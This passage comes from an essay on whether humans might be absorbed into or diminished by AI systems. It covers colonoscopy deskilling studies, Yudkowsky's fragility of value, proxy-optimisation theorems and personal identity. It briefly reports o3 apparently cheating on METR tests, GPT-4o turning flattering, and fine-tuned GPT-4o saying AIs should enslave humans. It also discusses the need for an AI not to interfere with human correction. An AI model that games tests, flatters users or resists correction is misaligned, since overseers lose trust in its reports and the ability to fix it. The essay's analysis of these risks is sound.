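Slonczewski calls what happened to the mitochondrion "degeneration", but it can also be seen as a success. The mitochondrion's descendants live in almost every animal, plant and fungus, and no complex life would exist without the merger. Hochberg says that a similar change involving humans would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because past transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life, even though the parts lost their autonomy.

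People have already given up much of their independence. Hardly anyone in a modern city could grow their own food, make their own clothes and treat their own infections, and few would give up antibiotics to be more self-sufficient. If people came to depend on AI in the same way, they might lose many skills and still live longer, richer and more interesting lives.

Another argument is that partnership is the only stable arrangement in which people continue to matter. The alternatives are to fight powerful AI, keep it as an obedient tool, lock it away or let it rule. A fight ends when one side wins. Competition pushes owners to give tools and locked-away systems more freedom, because freedom makes them more useful. If AI rules, people have no way to stop it from discarding them later. That leaves partnership, in which neither side can act without the other. For example, an AI might need approval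 from several human-supervised systems running different software before it could move money or launch weapons.

The argument excludes rule by AI only because it considers futures in which people still matter. Rule by AI might still be perfectly stable. At most, then, the argument shows that partnership is people's best hope, which doesn't make it likely. The competitive pressure that would free AI tools from human control would also act on AI partners, since a company that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't.

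The success of mitochondria also does not show that joining a larger system would be good for people, because a mitochondrion has no wishes that the cell could frustrate. People could become more numerous and secure, as mitochondria did, while losing most of what they enjoy about being alive. Slonczewski leaves open whether they would be more like the heroine of Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang*, whose brain runs a spaceship, or the human batteries in *The Matrix*. A reader of her essay suggested that the last human contribution would be to admire and judge what the machines made, which is close to the job of the office creatures in *AI 2027*.

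### Whether the system would need its human parts

Mitochondria have lasted because most cells die without them. A rule that AI must ask for human approval would create a much weaker dependence on humans, because anyone with enough power could repeal it.

A cell can lose even its mitochondria if something else takes over their work. *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (Karnkowska et al., 2016) describes a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla that has no mitochondria. It lives where there is little oxygen and gets its energy in other ways. Its ancestors still needed mitochondria to help make the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins require. They then acquired genes from other bacteria that let them make these clusters elsewhere in the cell, and the mitochondria disappeared after a partnership of more than a billion years.

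The jobs that Rainey and Hochberg leave to humans look easier to replace than that. AI runs on electricity, so supplying its energy means building and operating power stations, which robots might one day do. Reproduction, also on their list, only produces more people, so it is useful to the system only if the system needs people for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not need people, and if they are right, humans would be as dispensable as the mitochondria that the chinchilla microbe lost.

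Another difference is that humans reproduce outside the system. Mitochondria can multiply only inside cells and pass to the next generation in the egg, so their fate is tied to the cell's. A dating app may influence who has children with whom, but it isn't passed on to the children. Rainey accepts that there is no full evolutionary individual until the human–AI composite itself reproduces. In the earlier *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he distinguished changes in how information is stored and passed on from changes that also create a new unit of selection. AI could transform human life, as writing did, without making people parts of an organism.

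A government could link the two by letting people have children only if they used a particular AI. Even then, human genes would change slowly. Suppose 1% of people had a hereditary tendency to work well with AI, and it gave them 10% more surviving children than others. The tendency would take about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to reach half the population. With a 1% advantage, it would take about 11,500 years. AI companies now replace their models several times a year, so the machines would have changed greatly long before people had adapted to them.

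People could still become dependent on the larger system even if they reproduced independently of it. Couples can have children without a power grid, but many of those children would die if the grid failed for good. People already alive would also take little comfort from knowing that their descendants could in principle start again.

### What happens to skills that people hand to AI

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy. Doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this kind of AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months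 before and after it was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

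It is not clear that AI caused the fall, because the study was not a randomised comparison of doctors who had and hadn't used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can make a large difference.

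The pattern of the fall also calls for caution. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, a change small enough to be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, as one would expect if some of those rates had been high by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

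Even if AI caused the drop in detection, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. In an earlier experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues, people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the machine's marks may search less carefully when there are none. The skill would still be there, and a reminder might be enough to bring it back into use. Researchers could test this by taking the AI away for several months and seeing whether detection recovered.

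Studies differ on how much AI improves detection by the doctors who use it. In Poland, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was better than they did without it in the same period but no better than before it was introduced. Zhou, however, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a similar benefit in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. If both the Polish and the American results are right, part of the ability to detect adenomas has moved from the doctor to the system, so patients do better while the system works but worse than before if it fails.

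### What happens to skills that people never learn

A student who never learned a skill cannot recover it the way a doctor who has neglected it might. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Anthropic that tested learning. In it, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All of them could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The trial was small, had not been peer reviewed when the article appeared, and tested learning from only one task.

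A larger experiment suggests that the effect on learning depends largely on how the AI helps. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that they took alone. Students whose chatbot gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers did 127% better than students without AI on the practice problems, and about as well as them on the exam.

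So using AI does not inevitably cause this loss. But the students with the ordinary chatbot did well as long as they had it, and an employer who cared only about output might see no reason to pay for the version that teaches.

There is less evidence on long-term effects. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This looks more like a true loss of skill than the Polish result does, though the study concerns one group of accountants, who might have relearned the tasks quickly.

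For broader human traits, there are only predictions. *Being Human in 2035*, published in 2025 by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, canvassed experts on how AI would affect "core human traits and behaviors" within a decade. The experts expected mostly harm to nine of twelve traits, including empathy and deep thinking, and mostly benefit to curiosity, decision-making and creativity. The computer scientist Jonathan Grudin thought people who could work mechanically and did not miss creative work would prosper, and that in the long run humans might come to interact like ants in a colony. Ray Schroeder, a retired professor, predicted that AI would make people less selfish by reminding them how their actions affect others. The experts were not a random sample, and their answers are better evidence of what informed people worry about than of what will happen.

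### Why disuse is weak evidence of permanent loss

None of these studies shows that humanity is losing a capacity the way mitochondria lost genes. Forgetting a skill does not change a person's genes, so the children of a doctor who gets worse at spotting adenomas still inherit the same ability to learn.

Disuse can lead to inherited loss, but more slowly. Most mammals make their own vitamin C. The ancestors of monkeys and apes ate plenty of fruit, so those with a broken copy of the necessary gene did just as well as the rest, and the working version disappeared about 60 million years ago. Humans still can't make vitamin C and get scurvy without it in their diet. Suppose a gene that people no longer needed broke in one of every 100,000 copies passed from parent to child. The whole species would take, on average, at least 100,000 generations, or 2.5 million years, to lose it. Abilities such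 as memory depend on many genes, most of which also do other jobs, so selection would keep preserving them.

Genetic engineering or editing emulations could remove an ability much faster, but the cause would then be someone's decision rather than disuse.

A culture can also lose a skill within a generation if nobody teaches it. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich (2011), in *The Cultural Niche*, describe an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Inuit of north-west Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows, and their numbers fell. They were as intelligent as their parents and badly needed both tools, but failed to reinvent them. About 40 years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make both again.

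The Greenlanders recovered because another group still had the knowledge. If everyone handed a skill to the same AI systems, no other group would be left to teach it. Books and recordings would remain, and the AI itself might give lessons, but people would first have to notice that they had lost the skill and want it back.

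## What is lost when a statement of human values leaves something out

An AI could follow its instructions exactly and still eliminate a human capacity that the people who wrote them forgot to mention. Many omissions would hardly matter, but Yudkowsky argues that a few would destroy nearly everything worthwhile about the future, even if the rest of the instructions were perfect. He calls this the fragility of value.

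### The omissions that Yudkowsky fears most

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines minds that share almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and use all the resources within its reach to replay it until the end of time. Another mind might know which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should correspond to anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A third might value everything that people value except experience itself, and make real discoveries with no conscious being to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible, since it is unclear how much ability can exist without consciousness.

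He doesn't think every omission would be so serious. He also doesn't want the future to resemble the present, and he would be happy with a galaxy full of beings whose lives he couldn't understand. But he thinks such a future will exist only if something powerful has it as a goal, and that most possible goals would lead to something monotonous instead.

In an essay from the same month, *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would be worst, though he calls any such short list a fool's errand. The reasons for including sympathy and consciousness are fairly clear. Without sympathy, the future could be full of vivid and varied lives, but nobody would care what happened to anyone else. Without consciousness, there would be no lives in the sense that matters to most people.

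Boredom is a more surprising choice. On Yudkowsky's account, people want a steady supply of activities that teach them something new. They want to get bored with playing the same level of a video game forever, even if a few pixels change colour, but not with breathing, which they can't avoid repeating, or with thinking, which is part of who they are. Evolution may have produced this desire because exploring was useful, but people now want novelty for its own sake.

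The minds in the repetitive future would not find it repetitive, because they would have no capacity for boredom. Whether it would be worthless therefore depends on who is judging. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might think it close to ideal, and one reader of *In Praise of Boredom* had no objection to a future of pure bliss once everyone's suffering had ended. Other readers doubted that people want as much novelty as Yudkowsky supposes, because many are content to keep winning in the same way year after year, and some have played Mario Kart thousands of times. These examples show that people vary in how much novelty they need. They don't show that many people could do without any, because even a devoted Mario Kart player meets different opponents and does other things between races.

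### How much a list would have to cover

In his textbook *Ethics* (1973), the philosopher William Frankena gave a well-known list of things that people value for their own sake. Its 18 entries, many of which name several things, include life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, justice, achievement, self-expression, freedom, security and a good reputation. All three of Yudkowsky's qualities appear in some form. Consciousness is listed by name, mutual affection is close to sympathy, and a mind without boredom would stop seeking "adventure and novelty".

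Even so, the list doesn't mention humour or play. Perhaps they count as pleasures, but Frankena leaves open whether all pleasures are valuable or only certain kinds. Two entries end in "etc.", which a human reader can fill in fairly easily but an AI that followed the list literally could not.

Each value in the statement also needs the right definition, so adding the missing words wouldn't be enough. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who would count a slightly different shade of pixel as a new experience. By their standards, their civilisation would be full of novelty, but a human visitor would see them doing the same thing over and over. Other aliens might get bored so quickly that they never became good at anything. An AI instructed to provide "novelty" could create either world.

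The right definition may also be hard to find by looking at how people live now. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) compares three theories of what makes a life go well: good experiences, getting what one wants, and a range of objective goods such as knowledge and friendship. At present, much the same things, such as money, education and health, make a life better on all three theories. A civilisation that could design new minds might have to choose between the theories. It could make beings that felt constant bliss but knew nothing and had no friends, and their lives would go extremely well on the first theory but terribly on the third.

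### Why an omitted capacity shrinks

A theorem helps to explain why an AI might eliminate something that it has no instructions to harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but can change it only through a robot. The robot's objective is a proxy that covers some of these attributes and leaves out at least one. The model makes four main assumptions:

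- The person always prefers more of any attribute to less.
- All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so reducing one always makes room for more of another.
- Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.
- The robot keeps improving its score on the proxy as far as the world allows.

If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute its objective omits must be at its minimum. Suppose one of these attributes, friendship, were still above its minimum. The robot could reduce friendship slightly, spend the freed resources on something in its objective, and get a higher score, so it would not yet be in its final state.

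Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". If the omitted attribute is the ability to wiggle one's ears, the world may be better off spending the resources on something else. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or very bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The person then ends up below any given level of wellbeing, whichever attributes the proxy covers and however the robot pursues them.

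One example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the posts and the wellbeing of the community, which is extremely hard to measure. They include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective. As the system optimises these two, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. Under the example's formula for total value, the best possible system would score 20. A system that maximised only revenue and engagement would score about 14 if diversity and wellbeing fell to zero.

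The assumption about shared resources is less realistic than it looks. Friendship makes people healthier, so an AI that cared only about health would have some reason to preserve it. That reason would disappear if the AI found a drug that improved health as much with fewer resources. The theorem fits a superintelligence better than a weaker AI, because a superintelligence would be more likely to find replacements for things that are useful only as a means.

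### When one omission ruins everything

According to the theorem, an omitted capacity will shrink, but the damage depends on whether other goods can make up for the loss. Suppose an AI has 9 units of resources to divide among knowledge, health and friendship. With complete instructions, it would give each 3 units. If the instructions omitted friendship, it would give 4.5 units each to knowledge and health and nothing to friendship.

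The table compares two ways of calculating the value of the result. The first adds the square roots of the three amounts, so extra health can partly compensate for a lack of friendship. The second takes the cube root of their product, so if any amount is zero, the value is zero and the other two can't compensate.

| Knowledge, health, friendship | Sum of square roots | Cube root of the product |
|---|---|---|
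| 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 | 3.00 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 5.00 | 2.52 |

Leaving out friendship reduces value by about 18% if the goods are added together and by 100% if they are multiplied. A longer list reduces the loss only in the additive case. With 18 goods instead of three, leaving one out would reduce the sum by about 3%, but the product would still fall to zero. Even a small amount of the missing good would prevent most of the damage. As the bottom row shows, if the AI had to leave one unit for friendship, 84% of the value would remain under the multiplicative formula.

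These figures assume that friendship can at worst disappear, but some attributes can become much worse than absent. If the instructions omitted freedom from pain, for example, the AI might put people through agony whenever this freed resources for something on its list. Even if the values of the attributes are simply added together, the total could then be hugely negative.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of the future may well resemble a product of several factors. In a simple version of their model, each future has five independent factors, each with a random score between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future that does better than 99.9% of the others has a value of about 0.48, and fewer than 2% of futures achieve half of that. Nearly all the model's pessimism comes from multiplying the scores. If a future's value were the average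 of its five scores instead, about 69% of futures would achieve half the value of the corresponding top future.

Real human lives suggest something between the two formulas. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a person whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person may be much worse off as a result but still have a life well worth living. Most single capacities seem to work like this. People who have never fallen in love or who don't enjoy music can have excellent lives. Consciousness is the best candidate for a factor that multiplies everything else, since without it there may be nobody for whom life could go well. Boredom is somewhere in between, because a repetitive life could still be pleasant.

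"Losing most of the value" can describe very different futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare each future with roughly the best one humanity could achieve, which might fill billions of galaxies. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people in harmony with nature, and argue that on many moral views even this would fall far short. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes a warning that a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value need not be barren or hollow. Yudkowsky fears something much worse, a future with almost nothing good in it.

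A small target is not necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed for the arrangements that do. However, engineers could learn from the aeroplanes that crashed. People who give an AI a list of values would have the same advantage only if they could correct the AI after seeing what it did.

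### What correction would require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In one, the robot leaves everything outside its objective unchanged. It then can't raise its score by harming friendship, so a higher score means the person is better off. But the robot would have to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed. If its designers could list them, they could have included them in the objective.

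The other remedy is for the person to check the results regularly and change the objective. This guarantees nothing on its own, since the robot might destroy a great deal of friendship for a tiny gain in health before the next check. The safest course would be to switch it off immediately. But if the robot never wastes resources, and so reduces friendship only as far as it needs to, the person can list the attributes that matter most at the moment, let the robot make a small improvement, and write a new list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each small step then makes the person better off, as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up and doesn't interfere with the updates.

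At each step, the person lists the attributes where extra resources would do the most good and the least good, and the robot moves resources from the second group to the first. If the robot also leaves everything outside its current objective alone, this process eventually reaches the best possible state. Nobody has to write a complete list of values at the start, but people do have to recognise what they value when they see it running short.

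Relying on people to correct the AI could fail if they need the missing capacity to notice the problem. People who had lost their sense of beauty might not see anything wrong with an ugly city, and people who couldn't get bored would not complain about a repetitive life. They might sincerely tell the AI that its latest update was an improvement. People are more likely to notice the loss of friendship, because they can miss a friend for years. Correction works best for losses that hurt, so the AI would have to preserve people's ability to feel them.

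### Whether boredom would return by itself

Some critics of Yudkowsky think a list of human values wouldn't need to include boredom, because any mind that learns has to decide when to stop using the best method it knows and look for a better one. A mind that never got bored would get stuck with a poor method and achieve less, whatever its goals were.

This idea has some support in psychology. *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) proposes that boredom is the brain's way of tracking the value of exploring. One formula in the paper adds a bonus of √(2 ln *n* / *nᵢ*) to the reward a learner expects from each option, where *n* is the number of choices made so far and *nᵢ* is how often the learner has picked that option. The learner then picks the option with the highest total. After 100 choices, the bonus is 0.32 for an option picked 90 times and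 0.96 for one picked 10 times. The bonus for a neglected option keeps growing until the learner tries it again, rather as a person gets restless after too long on one task.

But a learner like this would explore less and less. Suppose one of its two options reliably scores half a point more than the other. It would pick the worse option about 36 times in its first 1,000 choices but only about 108 times in its first million, so well over 99.9% of those million choices would be the same. This supports Yudkowsky's reply that an efficient AI would explore thoroughly at first and then use the best method it had found repeatedly. People, by contrast, want new experiences even when they have little left to gain from them.

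The reply is weaker in a world that keeps changing, because old discoveries go out of date and exploring stays useful. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of *Value is Fragile*, one reader argues that a dull universe requires a single AI with an overwhelming advantage over everything else, because competing minds would have to keep adapting to one another. But Bostrom fears that this kind of competition would eliminate humour and play. The competitors might explore endlessly for better ways to manufacture something and never try a new game.

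Even an AI that kept exploring might not give anyone else new experiences. It could investigate a different galaxy every year while the people in its care relived the same afternoon. To care about human boredom, it would have to value other minds' experience of novelty, and its own need to learn wouldn't give it that value.

The same discussion includes rough guesses that human-like boredom has a "medium" chance of arising in evolved aliens and a "low" chance in an AI that cares only about making paperclips, and that a sense of humour is unlikely in either. Another participant fairly complained that the guesses came without supporting arguments. Hanson also remained unconvinced, and asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human values at all. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks lucky to people because they judge it by the values it gave them.

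### How wrong the values have to be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) that the argument for the fragility of values applies to humans as well as AI. If optimising hard for slightly wrong values leads to a nearly worthless future, the same should hold between people whose values differ slightly. One person's ideal universe might then be almost worthless to a neighbour, and giving power to the neighbour would be nearly as bad as giving it to an AI. Those who find this hard to believe have some reason to doubt that values are so fragile.

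Small mistakes in a statement of values matter more when an AI optimises hard for it. People who want to maximise total happiness and people who want to maximise average happiness can work together in a hospital for years, but they would disagree strongly about whether to fill the galaxy with people whose lives were only slightly happy. Similarly, an AI with a slightly mistaken idea of honesty might behave well in nearly all ordinary situations, but the mistake would have larger effects if the AI searched every possible arrangement of the world for the one that best fitted its idea. Making paperclips is a misleading example of this problem because that goal has almost nothing in common with human values.

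So an AI that made limited improvements could do a lot of good with an imperfect list of human values. Keeping the improvements limited would be difficult, since people might keep asking for more and a capable AI might keep finding ways to provide it.

Dividing power among several AIs could also help, as long as their lists had different gaps. If five groups each had a 10% chance of forgetting friendship, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all five would forget it would be one in 100,000. Real groups would probably make many of the same mistakes, especially if they copied from one another. Even if friendship survived in one part of the universe and knowledge in another, the result might still be poor on a view that requires both in the same life.

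### Values learned instead of listed

AI developers train models on enormous amounts of human writing instead of giving them a list of values to maximise. The models learn from this writing what people mean by friendship, boredom or a good joke. This has largely solved one of the problems with Frankena's list, because a current model can fill in the "etc." about as well as an educated person.

*Values in the Wild* (2025), by Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic, analysed about 308,000 conversations in which the company's Claude models had dealt with subjective questions, and identified 3,307 distinct values that the models expressed. That is more than 180 for each entry on Frankena's list, though many overlap and an AI did much of the sorting. Some values appeared mainly in particular situations, such as "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships. The result shows that models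 can raise considerations that fit the situation without a separate instruction for each one, but not that a model would protect those values if it had the power to trade them for something else.

Learning from text can also add values that nobody would have chosen. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and inferred the models' priorities from their answers. Larger models tended to choose more consistently. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developers presumably never intended. But such measurements may be unreliable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences of leading models varied greatly with the format of the question.

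Further training can have much wider effects than its designers expect. In a study that first appeared in 2025 and then in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. The wider effect did not appear when the examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

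A small amount of training on one narrow task disturbed many of the model's values, which suggests that learned values can be unstable and that they are linked. A designer who forgot friendship might still get an AI that cared about it, because in human writing, caring about friendship usually goes with kindness and honesty. If so, many values changing together would be a more likely failure than one value being left out.

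In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants and asks the model to use judgement, with only a few absolute prohibitions. It includes a list of values to weigh against one another, which the company describes as incomplete. If this approach works, the model may be able to infer a value the list leaves out from the reasons given for the others.

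However, an AI can understand a value without acting on it, as o3 apparently did when it cheated on METR's tests. The signals companies use in later training are also still proxies. Users' ratings measure whether an answer was pleasant or useful at the time, but not whether the user slowly lost the habit of thinking alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would apply to that training if it continued long enough and nobody changed the signal. In practice, companies change it, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became too flattering. Such changes are a rough version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, and they depend on someone noticing the problem in time.

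### Acting on what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a way to avoid choosing a list of human values. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and would act on that instead of their present instructions.

Someone might ask for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. An AI that knew this would give him box B. Extrapolated volition applies the same idea to people's values as well as their factual mistakes. If people listed their values and forgot friendship, the AI would predict that they would be horrified to find it missing, and would preserve friendship anyway.

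The word "coherent" in the title refers to agreement between people. The AI would act where their extrapolated wishes largely coincided and hold back where they conflicted or where it couldn't tell what people would want. Most people would probably want to keep friendship, so that would be an easy case. They might never agree about how much suffering to allow for the sake of freedom, and the AI would then have to leave that decision to them.

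The proposal's designers would still have to decide whose wishes count, which changes to a person count as thinking better, and how much agreement is enough, and they could get any of these wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill include a "wrong reflective process" among the single mistakes that could lose most of the future's value. The process itself might also eliminate a capacity. If people who thought a thousand times faster no longer found jokes funny, the AI might conclude that humanity didn't really want humour.

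In the discussion of *Value is Fragile*, one reader feared that combining everyone's extrapolated values could produce a future he would find horrifying. Someone replied that the horror probably wouldn't last, and that one human brain isn't competent to judge the whole future. This may be true, but an AI that had made a serious mistake could give the same answer.

Nobody knows how to build such an AI. It would need to predict billions of people in great detail, and making predictions detailed enough to be conscious could itself do harm. Yudkowsky later advised against trying to build the first advanced AI this way. The AI would also have to consult people while they still had the capacity, since people who had never felt bored might see no reason to bring boredom back.

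## Which losses would end a person or a species

An AI that eliminated boredom or friendship might make the future much worse without killing anybody. People often lose abilities and go on living, as when someone goes deaf or forgets her French. But if a mind lost everything except the ability to do a job, it is much less clear that the person would have survived.

Three questions about a survivor are easy to confuse: whether it is the same individual, whether it is still human, and whether it has kept what made survival worth wanting. The answers can differ. A man in a permanent coma is human, and most people would say he is the same man, but he has lost nearly everything he would have wanted to live for. One of Hanson's ems might keep all the memories and affections of the person it came from without being biologically human.

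The word "same" is also ambiguous. Identical twins may look and behave exactly alike, but they still need two passports, as Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) point out in *The moral self and moral duties*. Philosophers would call such twins qualitatively identical but numerically distinct. Conversely, a soldier may come home so changed that his wife calls him a different person, although he is numerically the same man and still owes his debts.

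### One mind, stripped step by step

Imagine an engineer called Nora who designs bridges. Over twenty years, surgeons replace most of her brain with electronic parts. Each part does only what the old tissue contributed to designing bridges. She first loses her enjoyment of music and jokes, then the memories of her life, then her sympathy and conscience, and finally her consciousness, if designing bridges doesn't require it. Her body stays alive, and her bridges are as good as ever. Moravec's streamlined minds go through something similar in software.

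In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke argued that a person extends as far back as her consciousness of her past, which most readers take to mean her memory. In his best-known example, the soul of a prince enters the body of a cobbler and brings the prince's memories with it. Locke thought it obvious that the result was the same person as the prince, and responsible only for what the prince had done. On this account, Nora would survive losing music but not losing her memories. Still knowing how to calculate the load on a girder wouldn't change this, because that knowledge isn't a memory of anything that happened to her.

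Thomas Reid objected to Locke's account with a story about a general who was once a young officer and, before that, a boy flogged for robbing an orchard. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's account, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy, which is impossible.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) avoids this problem by defining psychological continuity as an overlapping chain of strong connections, so the general can be continuous with a boy he has forgotten. Memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits all count as connections. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if there are at least half as many connections between them as nearly everyone has from one day to the next.

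Suppose Nora starts with the minimum number of day-to-day psychological connections that nearly everyone has, and each of 20 operations permanently removes a twentieth of that original number. After the tenth operation she has half left, which just meets Parfit's threshold for strong connectedness. After the eleventh she has 45%, so she is no longer strongly connected even to the Nora of the day before. If the surgeons had given her a new trait for each one they took, the chain of strong connections could have continued indefinitely. Parfit's threshold is only a rough stipulation, but on any threshold of this kind a person can survive far more loss if the lost traits are replaced.

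Parfit did not think the exact point at which a person ends mattered. In his Combined Spectrum thought experiment, scientists replace some proportion of his cells with new ones modelled on Greta Garbo's. He survives if they replace almost none, but if they replace all of them, the person who wakes up is just like Garbo and has no connection to him. For there to be an exact point in between, a single cell would have to make the difference between life and death, which is hard to believe. Parfit concluded that in the middle cases, once we know which connections remain, there is no further fact about whether the person is still him.

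He also argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, not identity. Suppose surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, and two people woke up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two people, and neither has the better claim. On his view, he would no longer exist, but this would be far less bad than ordinary death, because what he cared about in surviving would continue in both people.

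Nora could then ask how much of her is left, rather than which operation kills her. Parfit thought that distinctive connections should count for more than widely shared ones, such as knowing how to speak English. If so, keeping her textbook knowledge of engineering would preserve very little of Nora, though keeping an unusual talent for designing bridges might preserve slightly more.

In *An Argument for Animalism*, Olson (2003) argues instead that each of us is a human animal. The human animal in Nora's chair thinks, because it has a working brain. Nora is the only thinker in the chair, so she must be that animal. On this view, she survives all 20 operations as long as the surgeons leave alone the parts of her brain that keep her body running. But if someone moved her mind into a computer, she would not go with it.

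Most people's first reactions count against this view. Everett and colleagues asked 290 Americans to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger. Fewer than 9% thought the patient with the loved one's body was the loved one. Madden's *Personal Identity and the Self* discusses another difficulty, which is that conjoined twins may seem to be two people sharing one organism. Olson has a partial answer to the worry about brains. According to Gurba's *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* (2023), he thinks numerical identity is irrelevant to practical matters such as concern for one's own future. On that view, Nora could be the animal and still have no selfish reason to care what happens to it after the operations.

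Other accounts include narrative theories and a minimalist view on which a person lasts as long as bare sentience does, both mentioned in Schechtman's *Personal identity* (2017). The table shows the point at which Nora would end under four of the accounts.

| Account | What Nora has to keep | When she ceases to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Locke | Memory of her own past | When she loses the memories of her life |
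| Parfit | Enough mental connections from day to day | Around the middle, perhaps at no exact point |
| Bare sentience | Consciousness of some kind | When she loses consciousness |
| Olson | A living human organism | When her body dies |

If a competitive economy kept only the human capacities that were profitable, skill at work would be the only one sure to survive. No major theory of personal identity treats that skill as sufficient for a person's survival.

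### Why gradual replacement is not a guarantee

A well-known argument seems to support a better outcome for Nora. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. If the final silicon brain has no experiences, then the original experiences either vanish all at once when a particular neuron is replaced, which seems arbitrary, or fade gradually.

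Suppose a person's neurons are gradually replaced by chips that do everything the neurons did. If her experiences fade along the way, then at some stage she looks at a bright red apple and experiences only a faint pink, yet still says and believes that she sees bright red. She would be rational, attentive and badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that the experience most likely stays the same throughout.

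The argument depends on the chips preserving function in fine detail, including whatever leads the person to notice and describe what she feels. Nora's parts preserve only what helps her design bridges. Music could plausibly stop moving her, and she may well notice and say so. Her experience can fade in the ordinary way because the functions that went with it are fading too.

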